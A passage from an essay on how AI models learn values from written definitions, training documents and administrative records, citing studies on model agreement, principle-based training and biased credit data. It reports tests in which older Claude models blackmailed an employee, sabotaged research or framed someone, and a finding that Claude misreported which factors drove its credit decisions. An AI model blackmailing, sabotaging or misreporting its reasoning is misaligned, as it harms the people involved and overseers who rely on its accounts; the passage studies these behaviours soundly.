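The researchers then used real ChatGPT conversations to test whether longer definitions make different models agree. With the paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 conversations per 1,000. With the longer constitution, they disagreed in 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold reduction, the largest in the study. Disagreement fell for every model and category, though some reductions for hate speech were within the margin of error. Part of the improvement may come from the models flagging fewer conversations. The harassment constitution limits flagging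 to unambiguous cases, and as few as 16 conversations in the sample met its definition, which left less to disagree about.

People benefited less from the long documents. Three annotators who had the constitution for non-violent crime were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. In about 100 cases like a request to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators didn't flag the request, although the document lists piracy. Berlin and Swanda conclude that the annotators followed their own intuition instead of the written rule. If officials do the same with long manuals, their records will differ from the written rule, and a developer who reads only the manual will describe the labels incorrectly.

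Models can also apply a rule consistently when the rule is wrong. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65 percent of the conversations that annotators considered harassment. Many of the missed conversations were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. Later revisions reduced the share missed to 48 percent. A person had to decide whether inventing such a story is harassment or just rough politics, because agreement between models could not settle that question.

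Some of the remaining disagreements came from differences in how suspicious the models were of the user. The constitutions set a level of "conservatism" for this, but models given the same level still applied it differently. Like the 0.8 threshold, this level sets the balance between wrongful flags and missed ones. A definition that omits such a threshold leaves part of the value judgement to whoever applies it.

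### Training on principles and reasons

A written definition influences a model if the model reads it with each case. Developers also want models to absorb principles in training and apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic explains in its announcement *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it now gives its models reasons instead of a list of standalone principles, because it thinks models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations.

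In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how much the reasons given for a preference can matter when the examples are ambiguous. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and trained each on documents explaining a set of preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the second's to a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

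This is a small example of the identification problem. The cheese conversations fit both values, just as the 0.8 threshold fits four agencies, and the documents determined which value the model learned from the conversations. The documents also taught the values directly, but models trained only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly, so the conversations contributed too. Something similar might work with child welfare decisions if a developer added an honest account of why the agency made them, but nobody has tested this.

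In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied more serious misconduct in older Claude models. In fictional tests, a model working for a company had the chance to blackmail an employee, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The instructions that produced this reasoning may have improved the examples in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

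Training on material quite unlike the test also improved the model's behaviour. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Separately, training on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

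Most administrative files resemble the weaker training data, because they record what an official did without explaining why. Court judgments are an exception. Adding reasons to other files might help, but only if they are the real reasons. If the understaffed agency justified every closed case as respect for family privacy, a model could learn a value that the agency never held.

Explanations and detailed rules are both useful. Li and colleagues compared a document of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into more specific rules. Models behaved better with either longer version. In one model, reasoning that twisted the rules to excuse harmful conduct appeared in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the more specific rules and 2 percent with the explanations.

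These successes are far from complete. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found, for example, that training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. A developer who trains a model to respect local law in conversations about tax therefore has to test whether it also does so when it sorts neglect reports.

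### Objections

A model can learn a convention as a fact and still use it as a value. Texas's definition of neglect is a fact about Texas, and a model that repeats it when asked what Texas law says is correct. But a model that uses the definition to rank families, or applies it to a family in Maine, is treating it as a standard for who deserves attention. One can test for this by changing the definition while keeping the facts of every case the same. If different families then get help, the definition was acting as a value in that system.

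Collecting more records from more places tends to cancel out random slips, but not rules that a whole office follows. More data only gives a more exact estimate of a mixture that depends on who supplied the records, as with the American default in English. When comparisons are pooled, the Borda count can even choose an answer that most raters rank below another.

Even a correct average can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, which could equally be two counties:

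| | Share of people choosing A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

The model matches the overall figure exactly but has both groups backwards. Scale helps when the data identify the jurisdiction, because a large model can then learn many local rules separately.

The most troubling objection to following local rules is that an agency's past decisions may discriminate, and a model that reproduced them would discriminate too. In Weller and Barkett's credit data, the bank's apparent policy gave sex and marital status about as much weight as housing or property, and foreign-worker status only slightly less.

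After learning the bank's weights, the models relied more on legitimate signs of risk. For example, the average share of the total weight given to the state of an applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. Their reliance on sex and marital status stayed about the same, and four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status. Safety training may have taught them to resist discrimination, or they may have been unable to adopt the bank's policy, since they followed it poorly overall. Weller and Barkett can't tell which explanation is right.

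Much of the worry also comes from treating past practice as the local rule. Anti-discrimination law now restricts the use of several attributes in the old credit records, so a model that followed current law would have to depart from past practice. Specifying "the law in force" therefore sets a different standard from specifying "what the bank used to do", even for the same place.

Some current laws are also unjust, and conditioning on jurisdiction doesn't protect against them. A developer can set limits that apply everywhere, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that some perspectives should be off limits for steering. But those limits are value judgements too, and the developer has no public mandate to change a county's law. If a model won't apply a rule, it should refuse openly instead of quietly applying another, so that officials and the people they serve know there is a disagreement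 and can dispute it. Asking the model afterwards which factors it used is a poor substitute for this openness. In the credit study, Claude rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases but gave it little weight in its actual decisions.
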